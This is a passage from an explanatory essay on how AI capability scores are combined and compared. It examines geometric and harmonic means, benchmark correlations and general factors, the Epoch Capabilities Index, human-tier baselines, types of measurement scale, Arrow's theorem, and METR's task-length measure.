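The figure of 16 is not really a measurement either, because it depends on the floor. The true geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is 0, since a single zero makes the whole product zero. Fourati describes the floor as a minimal detectable competence, but nobody has detected a competence of one-millionth of human level. His formula is written for scores from 0 to 100, but the published 16 requires scores from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-100 scale, a floor of 0.000001 would make the geometric mean about 10.

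The next table gives his formula's results for GPT-5 when only the memory entry changes.

| Value used for memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Averaged measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-millionth of human level | 58 | 16 | 0 | 24 |
| 1% of human level | 58 | 39 | 9 | 36 |
| 30% of human level | 61 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

Raising the floor to 1% makes no visible difference to the ordinary average but increases the geometric mean by half. This matters because Hendrycks and colleagues award whole points and describe current models as scoring "near 0%" on memory storage. The difference between zero and nearly zero is negligible when adding up points, but it affects the geometric mean more than any other number in the table.

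In the last row, Fourati applies the formula to an imaginary successor to GPT-5 whose memory score has risen to 30% while its other scores stay the same. He takes the large jump as a sign that modest improvements in the weakest ability can bring disproportionate gains in coherence. But the jump follows from the formula and is not evidence about AI. No experiment shows that a model with that much memory would be more than twice as capable.

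The range of exponents is also a choice. GPT-5's curve is low and almost flat for negative exponents, so extending the range further below zero lowers the average. Averaging from 0 to 1 would give about 46, and averaging from −3 to 1 would give about 12. Fourati stops at −1 for practical reasons, because stricter rules give uneven systems scores near zero and milder ones hide their failures.

Fourati offers some outside support. GPT-5's total of 24 is closer than 58 to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which two versions scored about 18% and 10%, and GPT-4's total of 7 is close to its 6% on a hard reasoning test. This is weak evidence, because almost any total will be close to the score on some test. On his own list of 17 benchmarks, GPT-5.1's scores run from 1% to 94%.

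The result of a strict rule also depends heavily on how finely the tester divides the list of abilities. GPT-4 got full marks in four of the five areas of general knowledge and zero in the fifth, culture. Its ordinary average for knowledge is 80, but Fourati calculates a geometric mean of 6.3. Applied to the narrower skills, the same method cuts GPT-5's reasoning score from 70 to 19, or to 5 if every skill counts equally, and its hearing score from 60 to almost zero. Fourati concludes that even 24 is too generous. One could equally conclude that the method will score any system close to zero if the tester divides its abilities finely enough to find a gap.

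### Weak links in whole jobs

The best case for a strict rule comes from work that takes many steps. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published a model of production called the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the model, a product's value depends on the quality of all the steps multiplied together. Suppose a job has ten steps and a worker gets each one right 99% of the time. About 90% of the jobs come out right. If the worker gets one of the steps right only half the time, that drops to 46%, and perfecting the other nine steps would raise it only to 50%.

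Multiplying scores ranks systems exactly as the geometric mean does, so Kremer's model supports setting p at 0 where every step is necessary. The Remote Labor Index contains such cases. For example, a design project fails if a file is corrupted, however good the design.

The argument is weaker where a worker can find a way around a weak step. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two such workarounds in AI systems, which they call "capability contortions". Developers use a model's large working memory, the text it can attend to at once, to make up for its inability to store new memories. They also attach search engines to models that misremember facts. Hendrycks and colleagues think both workarounds create an illusion of generality, since relying on working memory takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

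That is a reason to expect strengths to make up for weaknesses on short tasks but not on long ones. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when it kept its full reasoning between moves. This fits the claim about short tasks but doesn't test the claim about long ones, because a game is much shorter than a month of office work. Whether strengths make up for weaknesses is therefore partly a factual question, and the answer can differ between jobs, so no single exponent is right for all of them.

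A weakness in one ability can also lower the scores for others before they are combined. Khoja and Hiscott argue that GPT-5 probably lost points for reasoning because of poor vision. Leading models of 2025 scored 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when they got the puzzles as text, and an engineer found that enlarging a visual puzzle, without changing its logic, made models much worse at solving it. On this account, poor vision lowered GPT-5's scores for both visual processing and reasoning. It probably also lowered the score for working memory, where 4 of the 10 points are for visual tasks. A geometric mean then lowers the overall score further because the individual scores are uneven.

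Strict rules also give strange results for people. A blind person with full marks on the other nine abilities would get 90 on the AGI score, but 25 under Fourati's geometric mean and about 0 under his harmonic mean. Neither of the last two figures seems a plausible measure of the person's intelligence.

A closer parallel to GPT-5 is Henry Molaison, an American who lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953. The surgeon William Scoville and the psychologist Brenda Milner reported in 1957 that he scored 112 on an IQ test after the operation, which is above average. Nobody who met him would have put his intelligence near zero. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so he would have scored very low on a measure of which jobs he could do alone.

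The two sides seem partly to be answering different questions. A strict rule fits the question of which jobs a system can do alone, because one missing ability can rule out a whole job. A milder rule fits better when asking how useful the system would be to someone who can cover for its weaknesses.

Strict rules also have a practical drawback, because the overall score doesn't rise until the worst ability improves. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI's models went from 0 to 7 out of 10 for reasoning and gained partial sight and hearing, but their minimum and harmonic mean both stayed at 0. This problem is one of Fourati's reasons for averaging over a range. It could also mislead people who watch for danger. Hendrycks and colleagues note that an AI able to engineer a pandemic pathogen, or one able to attack power grids and financial systems, could arrive before AGI does. Its score under a strict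 rule could still be near zero.

### Forecasting questions as combining rules

Every question about when AI will match humans contains a combining rule, though forecasters rarely discuss exponents. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the main question about general AI requires one system to pass several tests. The copy of the question on Longterm Wiki includes a long conversation with judges who try to expose the machine, the assembly of a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions using robotic equipment, an average of at least 90% on the 57-subject quiz MMLU, and a programming test.

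Under this minimum rule, brilliant conversation can't make up for failing to build the car, so forecasters are in effect predicting when the last of the skills will arrive. If a forecaster gives AI an 80% chance of passing each of four tests by some date, its chance of passing all four is 80% if the skills arrive together, but only 41% if they arrive independently. The more uneven the system's skills, the further the forecast for passing every test falls below the forecast for passing each one.

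Small edits to the wording can change how strict the rule is. Another version of the question also requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject. A model that scored 91% in 56 subjects and 40% in the remaining one would average just over 90%, so it would pass the first version but fail this one.

Metaculus also has a question about a weaker form of general AI, whose tests have included mathematics problems from a US college entrance exam and an old video game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. According to The Decoder, forecasters once moved their expected date from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year, and a single system must have all the skills. This condition matters in practice. AGI Society points out that an unreleased OpenAI model produced the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, while GPT-6 Astra formalised and checked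 it. Crediting one system with what both did would repeat the mistake of comparing a model with a committee of experts.

Other tests allow some failures. Gary Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of general ability. A system with an independent 80% chance at each task would have a 68% chance of passing under that rule, compared with 11% if it had to succeed at all ten.

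One of Burnell and colleagues' example profiles, a system above the human median on all ten faculties, is another case of the minimum rule. Most people would fail that test (only about one in a thousand would pass if the ten faculties were unrelated), so an AI that failed it might still have a better profile than most people in the sample.

An ordinary average can also be strict if the pass mark is high enough. In October 2025, Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a public model would have an AGI score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote in a note on his essay with Hiscott that newer models had made him more confident. A model above 95 has lost fewer than 5 points in all, so it must score more than 5 out of 10 on every ability. The system with amnesia would pass if the mark were 90. Even at 95, though, strong narrower skills can still make up for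 weak ones, since a model that couldn't plan or adapt at all would lose only 2 points.

Experts' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is worded. MIT Technology Review Insights' *The road to artificial general intelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which put the chance of unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task at 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the 50% date was 2116.

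The two questions, read literally, should get similar answers, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every job. The 69-year gap may arise because people asked about tasks picture a typical task, while people asked about occupations picture a particular job, such as a surgeon's or a nanny's, and then its hardest part. Both questions state the minimum rule, but the respondents may have applied it only to the second. The survey predates every model in this section except GPT-4, so its dates are a poor guide to current opinion, but the same problem applies when comparing a newer forecast about tasks with one about jobs.

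## Whether one underlying ability explains the scores

Weights and combining rules matter only because a system can be strong at one thing and weak at another. If all abilities rose and fell together, a system that led on one test would lead on every test, any weighting would give the same ranking, and a single number would lose very little information. Researchers can measure how closely abilities move together, as psychologists have done with people for more than a century.

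### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, even when the tests seemed to have little in common. He proposed that one general ability, now known as g, contributed to performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern across many populations and sets of tests. Psychologists use the term "general factor" for a single dimension that accounts for much of the variation across many tests.

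One common way to look for a general factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation among test-takers. This sum is called the first principal component. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.5 with one another, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The first component captures (1 + 9 × 0.5) ÷ 10, or 55%, of the variation. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only 10%. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, puts the usual share for people at 40% to 60%.

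There is good evidence that this factor doesn't just reflect the choice of tests. General factors from independently built sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and a person's position on the factor helps predict their education, health and job performance.

Psychologists still disagree about why people's scores on different mental tests correlate. Spearman attributed the correlation to a general factor, g, which he thought of as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on many small abilities, and that scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same ones. A more recent theory holds that skills help one another grow during childhood. On either of the last two accounts, g summarises a person's abilities without causing them.

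This dispute affects how far a single number can be trusted. The number can summarize results on tests people have already taken whether or not one ability explains all the scores, but if one does, the number is much more useful for predicting how someone will do on a very different task.

### How closely benchmarks agree

AI benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI compared the rankings from 17 benchmarks (15 according to its notes on method) and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. If scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with that correlation would put two randomly chosen models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. Subject matter made little difference, with a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

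Some of this agreement arises only because newer models are better at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks that include both old and new models will tend to agree. One of the benchmarks in Epoch's comparison covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and almost any test would rank the newer one higher.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of models improving over time. Across 19 models' scores on five benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science, the first component captured 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only how far each model scored above or below it. The first component still captured 77%. So a model that does better than expected for its release date on one of these tests usually does so on the others. The models' scores agree more across tests than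 people's do, although these five written tests cover a narrower range of abilities than a typical IQ test.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor in AI is weakening as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among those released in the following six months. But each group contains only seven models, and his statistical check didn't confirm a second factor in either period.

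His claim that models gain one skill partly at the expense of another is weaker still. When he subtracted the general factor from the scores, the remaining correlations averaged −0.24, which he took as a sign of hidden trade-offs. But the subtraction itself produces most of that result. His general factor weights the five tests almost equally, so removing it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. Each model's remaining scores then add up to about zero, so a model above its average on one test must be below it on another. With five tests, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25.

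Analyses of other collections of scores also find a dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 popular benchmarks, and treats this as a limitation of the benchmarks, many of which may measure the same thing. Agreement between tests is weaker evidence of one underlying ability if the tests are similar.

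Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, used a much wider collection of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, although developers and testers had published only 23% of the possible scores. They hid some of the known scores and tried to predict them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate with two factors. With results from five well-chosen benchmarks, they could predict a model's other published scores with a typical error of about 4 percentage points.

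That is strong evidence that a short summary loses little information about performance on current benchmarks. The remaining benchmarks can still be useful, though. Half the predictions miss by more than 4 points, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that running a test can expose a particular weakness.

Another explanation for the dominant factor is that some models are much bigger than others. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the "ability" researchers extract from benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size, because larger models do better at almost every task. Tests of people have no similar problem. When Kearns included model size in the statistical analysis, the dominant factor disappeared, and the resulting ability estimates predicted performance on unseen tests better than an existing method did.

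The number of factors also depends on how detailed the data are. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 individual questions and used three factors. One mostly reflected whether a model resists common misconceptions, a difference that an average over many benchmarks would hide.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI turns the idea of a general factor into a working measure. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted the method to AI. The index predicts a model's score on a benchmark with this equation:

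score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- The score is the share of the benchmark that the model should get right, from 0 to 1.
- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty.
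- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.08. For a model with an ECI of 150, C − D is 4.6, and 4.6 × 0.08 = 0.368. Since e^(−0.368) is about 0.69, the expected score is 1 ÷ 1.69, or 59%. ARC-AGI has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.21, so the same model should score 72% on it. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

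A computer estimates C, D and α together by looking for the values that best reproduce the published scores. This lets the index compare models that took different sets of tests. If one model took benchmarks 1 and 2 and another took benchmarks 2 and 3, benchmark 2 links them.

The equation can't fix the scale by itself. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences, and so all the predicted scores, unchanged. Doubling them all and halving the slopes changes nothing either. Epoch therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to those two, so an ECI of zero has no special meaning. (Whether the points are equal units is a separate question.)

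According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines 41 benchmarks. They include GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) and OSWorld (tasks on a computer desktop). Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet too easy. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get an ECI score.

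The choice of benchmarks implicitly determines how much each subject counts in the index. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence, a problem that also affects equal weighting. A subject with few benchmarks counts for very little. For example, the general index contains almost no cybersecurity tests, so a model could become much better at hacking without much change in its ECI. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index with 34 additional benchmarks, along with versions for mathematics and software engineering.

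The equation also assumes that a model with a higher C should score higher on every benchmark, since every slope is positive. This is a strong assumption, and the index treats any result in the other direction as prediction error.

Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully captures a model's capabilities. They use one because it is simple, and it works fairly well. Their index's predictions account for an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% on those with more than 40.

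The equation's prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

### What is left after the general factor

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI looked for the pattern behind such errors with a principal component analysis of the index's data. The first component captures about half of the variation in scores. The 12 benchmarks that contribute most to it all have similar, positive weights, so it looks like a general factor. The other analyses found a larger share. If 17 benchmarks all had a correlation of 0.73 with one another, the first component would capture about 75%. The difference is probably due in part to Epoch using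 a wider mix of tests for this analysis, including video, computer use and games, and having to fill many gaps in the data with estimates.

The second component, which Epoch named "Claudiness", gives high weights to tests of long computer tasks, such as office work in a simulated company. It gives negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude, and the lowest-scoring were OpenAI models, including GPT-5.

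Claudiness is only borderline significant by Epoch's statistical test, which compares each component with those in random data. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a similar second component in their own collection. Four of the five models at its top end were versions of Claude. Coding benchmarks were at the same end and competition mathematics at the other. This component may also partly reflect release dates, since several benchmarks at the mathematics end are from 2026.

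Epoch offers two explanations for the much larger first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, but customers want all of them, so developers work on them all at once. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same either way.

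The explanations predict different outcomes for skills that developers neglect. If a developer stopped training its models on mathematics and put all its effort into coding, the models' mathematics would keep improving in a deep world but stall in a contingent one. Epoch treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries is also evidence for that view, although such training might help with other tasks too.

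A direct test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and wasn't in any model's training data. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would support the deep view. But outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so they can't tell what counts as unusual. Benchmarks that the best models fail also attract the most attention, which could make unconnected abilities seem more common than they are.

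ARC-AGI-3 came close to being such a test, and the results fit both views. The best models failed it in March 2026 despite high scores on most other benchmarks, as the contingent view predicts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in September, which could reflect greater general ability or training on similar games.

The answer affects what an overall comparison can be used for. In a deep world, a model's ECI would be good evidence about untested tasks, but in a contingent world it would be good evidence only about the kinds of task developers are already working on.

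### Adding people to the index

All of this evidence concerns differences between models. Using the index to compare models with humans overall requires placing people on it.

In 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as if they were models. It collected published human baselines, sorted them into tiers and fitted them with the equation of Ho and colleagues. The tiers include skilled generalists, such as scientists answering questions outside their own field, and domain experts, who answer questions within theirs. The numbers are on the original scale of the Rosetta Stone paper, where GPT-5 scored 2.81 in the Lab's fit.

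| Human tier | Estimated capability | Date when the best models passed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Nearly reached at the time |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The Lab gave a range of May 2027 to March 2028 for the last date. It got these orderly-looking results by leaving out 8 of the 38 benchmarks. Most of those 8 were tests that people find easy and models have found hard, such as common-sense questions and simple visual puzzles.

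When the Lab kept all 38, the average human was rated more capable than the experts. The equation infers a benchmark's difficulty mostly from how models do on it, so a puzzle that models fail counts as very hard, and anyone who solves it gets a high capability rating. Average people had mainly taken tests that models do badly on. Three volunteers scored 100% on VPCT, which involves predicting where a falling ball will land. Skilled generalists had mainly taken hard scientific tests, and they scored 22% on GPQA Diamond, slightly worse than guessing among its four options. Adding estimates for the missing human scores moved most of the expert groups back above the average human, but the average human's rating still seemed too high.

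People beat the models on many of those benchmarks, so a comparison that leaves them out will tend to favour AI. The Lab does say that its results cover only technical and scientific skills. When one reader objected that the average human is still employable, the Lab replied that matching experts on closed questions doesn't mean replacing them at work.

Most tiers also rest on only two to four scores. The Lab's list of technical baselines has two for top performers, one from a leading player of a game about guessing where photographs were taken and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI is therefore projected to overtake an imaginary person with both scores in October 2027.

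### Four scales instead of one

In September 2026 the Lab published a larger study that put the human-easy benchmarks back and replaced the single capability with four. Each test-taker has four abilities, and each benchmark has four positive numbers that say how much it depends on each one. The model multiplies the abilities by those numbers, adds up the results, subtracts the benchmark's difficulty and converts the total into a score with an S-shaped curve. (A version without compensation, in which a test-taker needed every ability at once, failed to reach a stable answer.)

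The four axes come from the data, and the Lab named each one after the benchmarks that best define it. The table gives the Lab's results for the end of August 2026.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best AI models compared with people | Projected dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of hazardous biology and chemistry | Above every human tier | Already crossed |
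| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, software engineering tasks | Close to the skilled generalist | Committee of domain experts by mid-2027 |
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI-1, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT | Probably above the average human, below domain experts | Domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Older question answering | Mostly saturated tests of general knowledge and common sense | Unknown, since no frontier model has taken the defining tests | None |

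Four axes described the data far better than one. When the Lab tested each version on scores left out of the fit, the four-axis model's log-likelihood, a standard measure of predictive accuracy, was about 1,000 points higher than the single index's, with a standard error of 33. A four-axis version without the Lab's extra assumptions was only about 107 points behind the final model, so most of the gain came from the additional axes.

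This is consistent with the general factor among models. A single scale works worst for comparing models with people, because the average person does well on ARC-AGI and badly on MMLU, while many models have done the opposite.

The projected dates are less certain than the finding that one axis isn't enough. The Lab had scores for only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark, or about six scores for the average test-taker. Many different arrangements of abilities fit such sparse data equally well. At first, the Lab's repeated runs produced two different sets of axes, so it added two assumptions, including that each new model in a family probably improves on the one before it.

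The other assumption was that a domain expert is at least as good as a skilled generalist on every axis, and a committee at least as good as its members. This builds a kind of general factor for people into the study. The assumption is probably roughly true, but the Lab had few scores to test it with. A doctorate in chemistry, for example, is weaker evidence of skill at predicting where a ball will land than of skill at chemistry.

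Even with both assumptions, 4 of the 10 runs placed the human tiers differently from the other 6, and both placements fit the scores equally well. In the 4 runs, the best models would soon pass every human tier on agentic tasks but were still below the average human on fluid intelligence. The table above uses the placement from the other 6. Its dates also assume linear progress, and some of their 95% ranges extend as far as 2035.

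The three remaining axes also have problems. The tiers for agentic tasks are based on a few human scores. On scientific knowledge, every model since 2023 is above the human baselines, including models that were of little use to working scientists. The Lab attributes this to the tests mostly rewarding recall across a whole field. On one chemistry test, for example, people with chemistry doctorates scored 43%, while the best model scored 81%. The estimates for fluid intelligence were made before GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which would probably have raised the frontier on that axis.

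### Should people and AI share a scale?

*Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 forum post, argues that placing humans and AI on a one-dimensional scale is incoherent. Its author asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and got 401, yet the same model could write computer code and use dozens of languages. The author argues that the two don't belong on one scale because nobody could raise a human child to have that combination of abilities.

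This argument relies partly on models' blunders, and the blunder here didn't last. A commenter reported that OpenAI's o3, released the day after a similar list of failures appeared, produced exactly 269 words. The author replied that the example didn't matter much, because models were still about as good as experts at some things and useless at others, whatever those things were.

A stronger version of the argument does not depend on blunders. Suppose two models and two people each take a test of visual puzzles and a test of science questions.

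| | Visual puzzles | Science questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 20 | 60 |
| Model B | 40 | 80 |
| Person P | 80 | 30 |
| Person Q | 95 | 50 |

Model B beats Model A on both tests, and Person Q beats Person P on both, so one number is enough to rank the models or the people separately. But across all four, the two scores correlate at −0.63. Person Q is far ahead of Model B on puzzles and well behind on science, so Model B comes out ahead overall only if science is weighted more than about 1.8 times as heavily as puzzles. A general factor among models and another among people therefore don't give a single scale for both groups.

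For a common scale to work, the tasks that are hard for people should also be hard for models. The evidence for this is mixed. *HUME* (2025) compared people with nine language models on 19 combinations of text task and language, and found a correlation of 0.52 between how well people and models did. The square of that figure is 0.27, so the order of difficulty for people accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the order for models. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) looked at the marking of children's short answers and found no reliable link between the answers that human markers disagreed about and the ones that models marked badly. This is weaker evidence, because disagreement between markers may reflect a vague marking scheme more than a hard task.

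Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies how to test AI, wrote in *The Yale Review*, much as Karpathy had, that one skill often predicts similar skills in humans but not in AI. If this means that a model's results on one test don't help predict its results on another, the benchmark correlations show that the claim is too strong. The claim is much more plausible for individual questions, since models have failed simple arithmetic problems when an irrelevant detail was added. An average score over hundreds of questions can rise steadily while such failures continue.

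People who defend a common scale usually defend an approximate one. One commenter on the forum post expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. If so, a single scale would mislead only during that period, because before and after it one side would be ahead on nearly every task. By the Lab's figures, models passed people on its scientific tests by 2023 and will pass the best human performers on fluid intelligence in mid-2028, so the transition takes about five years and we are in the middle of it.

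## Whether a score shows how far ahead or only who is ahead

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab projected its dates by extending lines on a chart. A straight line shows steady progress only if every step up the vertical axis represents the same increase in capability. Averaging several scores also requires equal steps. Whether AI scores have equal steps depends on the type of scale.

### Three types of scale

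A thermometer marked only "cold", "warm" and "hot" has an ordinal scale, which shows only order. Hot is above warm, but the marks don't show whether the gap between warm and hot is larger than the gap between cold and warm.

Celsius is an interval scale, on which equal gaps mean equal differences. A rise from 20 to 30 degrees is half as large as a rise from 100 to 120, and the same is true in Fahrenheit (18 degrees against 36). But 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C, because 0°C is the freezing point of water, not absolute zero. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, on which multiples are meaningful. The two temperatures are 293 K and 283 K, so the warmer one is about 3.5% hotter.

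The type of scale determines how we can change its numbers without losing information. On an ordinal scale, we can use any new numbers that keep the order. On an interval scale, we can multiply every value by the same positive number and add a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. On a ratio scale, we can multiply but not add a constant.

### An average that changes sides

Suppose an AI scores 25 on one test and 0 on another, while a person scores 9 on both. The AI has the higher mean, 12.5 against 9. If every score is replaced with its square root, the AI has 5 and 0, the person has 3 on both, and the person has the higher mean, 3 against 2.5. The ranking on each test is unchanged, with the AI ahead on the first and behind on the second.

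If the scores show only order, the square roots describe the results as well as the original numbers do, so there is no fact about who has the higher average. If the scores are on an interval scale, taking square roots isn't allowed, and the permitted changes never reverse the result. Doubling every score and adding 10, for example, leaves the AI ahead by 35 to 28. (The two tests also need a common unit. Tripling the scores on the second test alone would put the person ahead by 18 to 12.5, which amounts to giving that test three times the weight.)

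The same reversal can happen with ordinary ways of reporting scores. In the earlier example of the runner and the weightlifter, the friends averaged the percentages of adults each athlete beat, and the lifter won by 67.5 to 64. If they had converted those percentages into standard deviations from the average, assuming a bell curve for both events, the runner would have won by 0.77 to 0.70. Going from 95 to 98 percent adds only three points to a percentage, but in standard deviations it is about as large a gain as going from 40 to 56.

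A system that is ahead on both tests stays ahead on both after any renumbering of the scores that keeps their order, so its average stays higher too.

### Combining rankings alone

Order is the safest thing to infer from scores, so a tester might try to combine only the rankings. Suppose a person and two models take three tests.

| Place | Memory | Reasoning | Vision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Person | Model A | Model B |
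| Second | Model A | Model B | Person |
| Third | Model B | Person | Model A |

The person beats Model A on two tests out of three, Model A beats Model B on two, and Model B beats the person on two, so counting wins in each pair does not give an overall ranking.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings fully avoids this kind of problem. He was writing about voting, but tests can take the place of voters and systems the place of candidates. He wanted a rule that turns any set of rankings of three or more candidates into one consistent overall ranking. The rule should put A above B whenever every voter does, and its order for A and B should depend only on how the voters order those two. The only rules that meet these conditions are ones in which a single voter always gets their way. For tests, this would mean that one test decides every comparison and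 the others count only when it produces a tie.

A tester can avoid this result by using scores whose amounts are comparable, but that brings back the square-root problem. Another option is to leave some pairs unranked, as Amartya Sen proposed. Arrow's theorem also matters less when the tests mostly agree. Benchmarks tend to rank models similarly, so circular rankings should be uncommon among models. They may be more common when people are included, because people and models often have opposite strengths.

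The philosophers Brian Hedden and Jacob Nebel have used this branch of mathematics to study concepts with several dimensions, such as welfare, democracy and biodiversity, including cases where the dimensions have different types of scale. AI tests often mix scales in this way. The time taken on a task is on a ratio scale, while a judge's preference between two essays may show only order. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya rules out combining such dimensions under conditions that seem plausible. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem relies on too strict a view of what measurement allows, and that a more flexible view leaves many ways to reach an overall ranking. So "more capable overall" may still be meaningful, though the impossibility results show that rankings alone can't settle it.

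### The "no good y-axis" argument

AI researchers mostly publish numbers and not bare rankings, so it matters whether the steps between those numbers are equal. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps. (The y-axis is the vertical axis of a chart.)

A test score reflects capability only indirectly, because the score has to track what the test measures, and what the test measures has to track what people care about. Loose connections are enough to show who is ahead. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at maths. But we could say the first is 50% better only if both connections were almost exact. They are in sprinting, where a time over 100 metres is very close to what we mean by speed. In football, Zinedine Zidane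 was much better than an average professional, but not because he ran many times faster, and there is no unit for how much better he was.

Lewis thinks a score could relate to value in almost any way. For an autopilot, the last fraction of a percentage point of reliability may matter most. For scientific breakthroughs, getting from 0% to 1% may matter more than all later gains.

Game ratings come closest to a real ratio scale. The Elo system used in chess is based on a measure of strength in which doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. This works because being good at a game is almost the same as winning it. But the best chess programs never lose to people, so their odds of winning have no upper limit, and we would hesitate to call them infinitely better at chess.

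The Epoch Capabilities Index defines equal steps using an S-shaped curve that converts capability into benchmark scores. The curve treats a rise from 27% to 50% as the same improvement as a rise from 50% to 73%, or from 73% to 88%, but nobody has measured whether these improvements are equal. When Ho and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line cut off at each end, it fitted the data about equally well (both explained between 86% and 87% of the variation). On the straight line, the last of those three rises is only about two-thirds as large as each of the others.

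Lewis accepts that using a different curve would hardly change the broad picture. He worries more about the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models. He says Epoch nonetheless treats the index as linear in capability, or at least in how impressive models are. An early version of the index implied that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, while many people had felt the opposite. On Lewis's view, the index can't show which step was larger.

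The mix of benchmarks can also change how fast a score rises. Suppose models gain 10 points a year at reasoning and 2 at everything else. An index that weights the two equally rises by 6 points a year. If researchers then add so many reasoning benchmarks that reasoning gets 80% of the weight, the index rises by 8.4 points a year, which is 40% faster, even though the models are improving at the same rate as before. Something like this may have happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared just as developers began releasing models trained to reason.

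### Measuring ability in hours

A scale made of hours seems to avoid these problems, since time has a true zero and equal steps. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit organisation in Berkeley that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the software tasks they can complete. It first has skilled people do each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful people's times, according to *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks*, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. METR then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

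P = σ(α(ln h − ln t))

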